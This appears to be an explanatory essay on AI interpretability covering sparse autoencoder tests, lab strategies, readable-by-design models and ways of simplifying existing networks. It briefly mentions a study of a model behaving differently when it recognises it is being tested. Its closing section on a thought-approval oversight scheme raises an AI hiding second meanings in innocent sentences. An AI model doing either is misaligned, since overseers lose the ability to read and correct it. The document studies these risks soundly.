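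Using this method, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another represented music genres that express discontent. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

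*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are real. Its first test used artificial hidden states, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the hidden states, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

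This is a serious weakness for a designer looking for strange concepts. A concept that matters only in unusual situations is easy to miss, because leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions they had handicapped. In one version, the features' directions were random and never changed. In another, the directions started at random and could turn by no more than about 37 degrees. In a third, the hidden states that would activate each feature were fixed at random. If the usual tests detect real concepts, the handicapped versions should do much worse.

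| Test | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the hidden state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Matching a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second test resembles the way researchers usually name features. A language model generates a description from passages that activate a feature, and another model uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate it. In the last test, researchers might try to make the model being studied place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

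The closest matches came from the version whose directions could turn a little, and that version had considerable room to learn. With completely fixed directions, the score for reproducing the hidden state fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts was about 0.6, so training does have some effect. But a feature can have a convincing description even when its direction has barely moved from a random starting point. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a familiar idea by chance.

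Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that every new type of sparse autoencoder should be required to beat the handicapped versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists instability among the method's problems, meaning that training again from a different random start can produce different features.

The description test has the same weakness as the test of individual weights in sparse models. If an autoencoder correctly found a concept that no human shares, the feature would probably score badly, and researchers might discard it as noise.

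### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic has kept the ambitious goal. In his essay, Amodei said the company aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" with interpretability by 2027. He would bet on a true scan for AI only within five to ten years, by about 2030 to 2035. The 2027 goal now looks demanding, because in November 2026 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still found it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that tests of behaviour miss.

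*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, reports that Google DeepMind's team spent a year shifting from trying to understand whole networks to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test now and which resemble problems they expect to face later. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading the reasoning it writes out, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

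In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Adding a simple direction to the model's hidden states worked better than more complex methods. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

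Nanda's view is important evidence about premise 3 as well as premise 4, because he led the work on the addition network, which produced one of the most complete explanations of a network to date. If he is right, post-hoc methods may catch particular problems without ever giving a designer a full list of a model's concepts. That strengthens the case for building readable systems, provided that they can do better.

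Reading a model's written reasoning is simple, but the model's answer may not depend on that reasoning. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested this in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Qwen scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that everything affecting the next token also shows up in the written explanation, and 1 means that none of it does.

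A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. A field that funds only work with a visible use within ten years might therefore miss its most important discovery. This seems a fair warning against everyone switching to the new approach, but it doesn't show that any particular ambitious project will succeed.

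Google DeepMind still provides the older tools. Its *Gemma Scope 2* includes sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma models, along with *transcoders*, which imitate a step of the network's computation using sparse features. OpenAI has supported building readable systems through its sparse models, though it doesn't expect them to compete with its best models. No leading laboratory has proposed replacing its main product with a readable system.

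### Does readability have to cost capability?

Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their argument starts by conceding that a strict concept bottleneck does lose something. Let Z be the hidden state, C the concepts computed from it, Ŷ the prediction made from the concepts and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

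where I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the hidden state they come from, and the prediction can't contain more than the concepts. If the concepts leave out anything useful, the model will be less accurate.

Their solution is to add a residual that can use the missing information, as Steerling does, but to control it more tightly. Two conditions apply:

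- **Isolation.** The concept part trains as if the residual didn't exist. The residual then learns to correct its predictions, but can't influence how the concept part learns.
- **Consistency.** Changing a concept has the same effect on the score whether the residual is on or off.

Suppose a model scores a picture for "apple". The concepts "round" and "small" together contribute 2.0, and a residual that responds to texture contributes 1.5, so the total is 3.5. If removing "round" lowers the concept part to 1.5, consistency requires the total to fall to 3.0. Without isolation, texture might have been so useful during training that the model never learned to use "round".

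The researchers tested the design with 623 concepts on small language models trained on simple stories. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary opaque model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their design did best among the readable models. When they switched off its residual, its perplexity rose to about the level of the concepts-only model.

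The experiment by Barbiero and colleagues doesn't quite support their summary's claim that their models match opaque ones without any compromise on interpretability. The best readable model nearly matched the opaque one, but most of its fluency depended on the residual, which no concept describes. Much of the trade-off between interpretability and performance therefore remains in the residual.

In the new design, changing a concept had on average about two thirds of the effect it had in the concepts-only model, compared with about a third when the residual was uncontrolled. A designer can therefore rely more on the named concepts, though they don't account for everything the model does.

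The other measured drawbacks of readable systems vary enormously. Steerling's base model scores somewhat below comparable open models and its instruct version well below them, while OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. Rudin's rule list apparently has neither drawback. The difference seems to depend on how much of the task people can already express in concepts they understand. Three rules can capture most of what anyone can predict about rearrest, whereas 623 concepts aren't enough to capture a children's story. If so, the drawbacks will be greatest where a model relies on concepts that people lack, which is where the June 2024 proposal most needs readability.

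That proposal might avoid this problem, because it would let the AI form its own concepts instead of restricting it to a human list. Nobody has built a capable system of that kind, so we don't know how much the design would reduce performance.

### Changing a model that already exists

Some methods start with a capable opaque model and make it easier to read, which avoids repeating its original training. Draye and colleagues do this by adding a switch to each connection through which one token can receive information from another. Extra training then turns off as many switches as possible while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target. If the loss rises too far, the training automatically puts less weight on removing connections.

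The small increase in loss mentioned earlier for OLMo-7B corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2% higher with 0.22% of the connections left. These penalties are tiny compared with those of training a model with sparse weights from scratch, although the components stay dense.

Yan and colleagues keep the original model but express its weights in a different form. A step in a network multiplies a hidden state by a large grid of weights, W. They look for two grids, A and B, that contain mostly zeros and satisfy W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B then connects to only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can test it separately. The method matched the accuracy of rival methods with less than 1% of the data they used.

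They applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but in a model that large they replaced only one grid at a time. They replaced all the main grids together only in GPT-2 Small, where they also had to adjust the new weights to stop small errors from building up. It is still unknown whether a complete rewrite of a large model would behave like the original.

A designer can also attach a readable part to an unchanged network. Barbiero and colleagues showed pairs of pictures to Moondream2, a model that handles images and text, and asked which was redder. It often answered wrongly, and its choice could depend on which picture came first. They then ordered a set of example pictures by redness and matched each new picture to the example with the most similar hidden state. This ranked the new pictures perfectly without any retraining, so the network already contained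 the information.

The repair worked because people know what "redder" means and could put the examples in order. Nobody could prepare such a series for a concept that people don't have. The first two of these methods are therefore more relevant to unnatural abstractions, since they simplify the network without specifying its concepts in advance.

### Reading a system and steering it

Yudkowsky also worries that machine learning can't reliably aim an AI at a chosen target, even if the AI has a concept of that target. Readable models allow some steering. In the story experiment, raising the activation of a group of concepts from 0 to 1 more than doubled the probability of words associated with them. But making a model write about kindness is very different from making it kind, and none of these experiments gave a model a goal and checked whether it kept that goal in new situations.

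*AI Transparency*, a proposal to build an AI that thinks in English, relies on stopping the system instead. All the AI's plans would have to pass through small memories that hold one short thought at a time. A person would read each thought and approve it before the next one. The proposal argues that people need many steps to make a complicated plan, so someone who could read another person's mind and had a stop button could always interrupt in time.

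The arrangement would be very slow. A memory of a few thousand bits holds perhaps 60 words, which take about 15 seconds to read, so approving 10,000 thoughts would take about 42 hours without a break. The AI might also learn to give innocent sentences a second meaning, although according to the proposal this is unlikely because training would give the AI no reason to do it.

Even its author accepts that transparency doesn't solve the safety problem, because somebody still has to align the AI's goals with human ones. A designer who sees that an AI has learned the wrong goal can switch it off, which is very valuable, but they may still not know what training would have produced the right one.
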